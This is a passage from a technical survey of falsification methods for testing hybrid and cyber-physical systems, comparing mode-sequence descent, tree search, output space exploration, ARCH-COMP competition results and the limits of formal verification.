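Combining the distances into one number can lose this advantage. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, give the example of a car that must go faster than 20 whenever its engine exceeds 4,000 rpm. The usual score at each moment is the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20. At 2,000 rpm and a speed of 60, these are 2,000 and 40, so the score stays at 2,000 even if the car slows to 25. They instead pursue one condition at a time, choosing between them by how much progress each has allowed. This made the search almost completely insensitive to the choice of units.

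### Descent within one sequence of modes

The fuel reserve in the example varies smoothly only among runs in which the same rules fire. Researchers who test *hybrid systems*, which mix continuous motion with discrete modes, have developed search methods based on the same fact. They call the condition that permits a switch between modes a *guard*.

Abbas and Fainekos (2011), in *Linear Hybrid System Falsification Through Descent*, measure how close a run comes to an unsafe set of states that belongs to one mode. If the run never enters that mode, the score is infinite. They therefore divide the problem into choosing a sequence of modes and finding the worst run within that sequence. Their method, RED, does the second part:

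1. Simulate a run that enters the unsafe mode, and find the moment at which it comes closest to the unsafe set.
2. Calculate an ellipsoid of nearby starting states from which every run passes through the same modes in the same order.
3. Search the ellipsoid for a start that brings the run closer to the unsafe set.
4. Repeat from the new start until there is no further improvement.

Abbas and Fainekos prove that, under their assumptions, the path varies smoothly with the starting state inside the ellipsoid, so a standard optimiser can follow the slope. They choose the sequence by *simulated annealing*, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse result so that it can escape a local optimum.

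One test on a navigation problem used 20 searches of about 1,000 simulations each. Annealing combined with descent found a failure, while annealing alone got no closer than 0.31 to one. With up to 5,000 simulations, annealing alone did better, coming within 0.002 of a failure on average, compared with 0.62 for the combination, apparently because descent kept settling into local minima. Descent is therefore most useful when simulations are scarce. It also requires the equations of motion in every mode, and these must be linear.

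A tester without those equations can still group runs by their logged mode sequence and fit a separate surrogate to each group. A treed or jump GP has to infer such groups from the scores, but the log identifies them directly, even when runs in different groups have equal scores. This only works for mode sequences that some run has already followed.

### Searching a tree of inputs

The two-layered search by Zhang and colleagues in 2018 looks for a promising sequence of inputs instead of modes. It divides a run of the simulated car with an automatic gearbox into five periods and chooses one of 15 regions of throttle and brake settings for each. The upper layer builds a tree of these choices, favouring branches that have produced low scores or that it has rarely visited. The lower layer picks exact settings within the chosen regions and adjusts them to reduce the score.

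The full tree has 813,616 nodes, and the search could add at most 20 to 40 of them. Even so, the tree helped optimisers break two difficult rules. One is broken if the car reaches high speed and then brakes hard enough before the end, and the other if the engine speed peaks and then drops within a second. Without the tree, three ordinary optimisers broke these rules in at most four of ten trials, and random sampling never did. With it, the same optimisers broke them in seven to ten of ten trials, though they usually took longer.

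The tree search still ranks its branches by score, so a flat score gives it no guidance. On one fuel-control rule, random sampling succeeded in all ten trials, and every version of the tree search did worse.

### Spreading tests over observed outputs

Ernst and Fejlek (2024), in *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals*, ignore the score altogether while choosing runs. Their method, *Output Space Exploration* (OSE), tries to make the system behave in as many different ways as possible:

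1. Pick one, two or three random targets, such as a speed of 90 after 12 seconds. The targets may lie slightly outside the range seen so far.
2. Find the earlier run whose outputs came closest to the targets.
3. Change some of that run's inputs at random, mostly by small amounts but occasionally by large ones.
4. Simulate the new inputs and store the result.

A run with unusual outputs is the closest match for many possible targets, so the method picks it often and explores around it. Because the method does not use the score, one set of runs can be used to check any number of requirements.

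One requirement on the gearbox model shows why this helps. The car violates this requirement only by exceeding a speed of 50 in the first ten seconds, being in first gear at some point in the next ten, and being in fourth at some point in the last ten. Gear takes only four values, so the score is the same across large regions of neighbouring inputs. CMA-ES, the optimiser that stalled on the gear-4 rule, therefore almost always stops at once. It failed in all ten trials, whereas OSE succeeded in nine.

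Uniform random sampling found no failure of this rule in ten batches of 10,000 runs, so, with 95% confidence, fewer than about one in 33,000 inputs cause a failure. OSE usually found one of these inputs within 10,000 runs. This is good evidence that outputs can guide a search to rare failures when the score cannot.

The full comparison covered 16 requirements on a simple integrator, 40 on the gearbox and 18 on a line of five cars following one another, with ten trials each. The table gives the number of successful trials. The first four methods had 20,000 runs per trial shared across all the integrator's requirements, and 10,000 for each of the other systems. Hill climbing had up to 2,500 runs for each requirement.

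| Method | Integrator (of 160) | Gearbox (of 400) | Five cars (of 180) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random inputs | 34 | 237 | 36 |
| OSE's random changes, applied to any earlier run | 56 | 323 | 117 |
| Random inputs, favouring simple patterns | 147 | 359 | 179 |
| OSE | 143 | 385 | 175 |
| Hill climbing on the score | 160 | 382 | 129 |

Spreading the outputs has a large effect on all three systems, as shown by the second and fourth rows, which differ only in that respect. But sampling simple input patterns did almost as well as OSE overall and often found failures sooner. Hill climbing did best on the integrator, where the scores are useful for guiding the search.

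OSE's success also depends on which outputs it explores. On the gearbox, with single targets, it succeeded in 339 trials when it explored by gear alone, 341 by engine speed alone, 376 by speed alone and 385 by gear and speed together. Gear is a mode label, and using it alone was barely better than picking earlier runs at random. Engine speed is continuous but did no better, so a continuous output isn't always a good guide. Exploring too many outputs at once also lowered the success rate. Ernst and Fejlek chose speed for the main comparison after trying the alternatives on the same requirements, which may slightly overstate OSE's performance.

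### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

An annual competition lets teams compare falsification tools on shared problems. Eight tools took part in the latest round, with ten trials per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per trial. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), who describe the round in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, declined to name a winner because the tools differ so much and not every team attempted every problem.

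ATheNA comes closest to using knowledge of the controller. Its team reverse-engineered each model and wrote extra guidance for the search by hand. This guidance sometimes helped, but evidently it could also steer the search to the wrong place. For a rule that the car must stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it, ATheNA succeeded in five trials and random testing in one. For the same rule about fourth gear, ATheNA failed in every trial, while random testing succeeded in three.

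CRLFal, a new method, trains a neural network to choose inputs during the run. It rewards the network at each step for how much the current behaviour contributes to breaking the rule, instead of waiting for a final score. On a hard requirement about the gap between two of the five cars, it found a violation in eight trials, after about 44 simulations on average, while random testing never found one.

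Part-X, which fits a separate GP to each box, found no failure of that requirement and gave an upper limit of zero for the failing volume. It gave the same limit for another requirement on the five cars, although it had found failures of that one in all ten trials. A volume estimate from local GPs can therefore be zero even when the tool has already found a failure.

Another new tool, GLLMPro, uses the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs based on the requirement and earlier scores. In every trial, its first simulation violated a simple speed limit. With a fixed input format, it took an average of 161 simulations to violate the fourth-gear rule, compared with 48 for random testing.

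The competition also has too few hard problems with known answers, so the 2025 round added five artificially generated systems (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*). In 2026, none of the tools with a reported result for the second of these systems found a failure.

### Where the records run out

A supplier may provide a working simulation but no access to its internal variables. FalCAuN, another tool in the competition, instead learns a state machine from inputs and outputs. But it samples the outputs at intervals, and the organisers could not confirm some of the failures it reported because it had ignored what happened between samples.

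A neural network that chooses among named actions provides one useful distance, the gap between its two best scores. In the collision-avoidance prototype for unmanned aircraft, a small gap means that the advisory is about to change, though both turns may be safe. A network that outputs a continuous steering angle has no such gap to log. Its internal units switch on and off, but 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and none has a label that would help a tester. In the competition, no tool found a failure in a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network, which leaves open whether one exists.

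A system that issues one of five advisories every second can produce about 10¹¹¹ different sequences in a 159-second encounter. Most are physically impossible, but too many remain for a tester to search each one separately. Grouping runs by sequence would leave nearly every group with a single run. A tester can instead group runs by their last few advisory switches, at the risk of combining runs that behave differently.

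A log of a controller's internal data can miss the cause of a failure if nobody thought to record it. When the Airbus software's 1.2-second memory ended, the computers accepted a fresh value without comparing the sensors. The code had no switching condition at that point, so a log of every condition would have missed it. A tester who suspected that the moment mattered could have recorded the time from the end of the memory to the start of the second spike. For delays of 6, 12 and 18 seconds between spikes, this time is 4.8, 10.8 and 16.8 seconds. These values lie on a straight line that reaches zero at a delay of 1.2 seconds, and the dangerous delays are just below that.

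### What formal verification can rule out

Formal verification covers all scenarios, including those between tests. Abbas and Fainekos compared their search with SpaceEx, a tool that calculates a region containing every state the system can reach within a given number of mode switches. If this region doesn't touch the unsafe set, no run within that number of switches can fail. If it does, the result is inconclusive, because the region also includes states the system can't actually reach.

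Neither the paper's own search nor SpaceEx settled whether the system can fail in a navigation problem with 16 modes. The search came no closer to the unsafe set than about 0.285. Under coarse settings, the region SpaceEx calculated overlapped the unsafe set. Under the finest settings, the two almost touched after more than an hour and a half, and SpaceEx still hadn't covered everything the system could reach.

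System size seriously limits verification tools. Geretti and Collins report in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* that five tools worked on seven problems in the 2025 competition for systems with nonlinear motion, and only three of the problems included hybrid behaviour. Zhang and colleagues note that a modern car can contain 100 million lines of code and components from outside suppliers that nobody can analyse this way.

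A proof also applies only to the model and assumptions behind it, as with the proofs for collision-avoidance networks. A mathematical model may leave out the compiled software, its clock and sensor faults, which a simulator can include.

Abbas and Fainekos suggest searching for failures first and then trying to prove safety. The search finds the runs that come closest to failure, and the designers change the system to increase those margins. With larger margins, a coarse calculation can prove safety even though the region it produces is too big.
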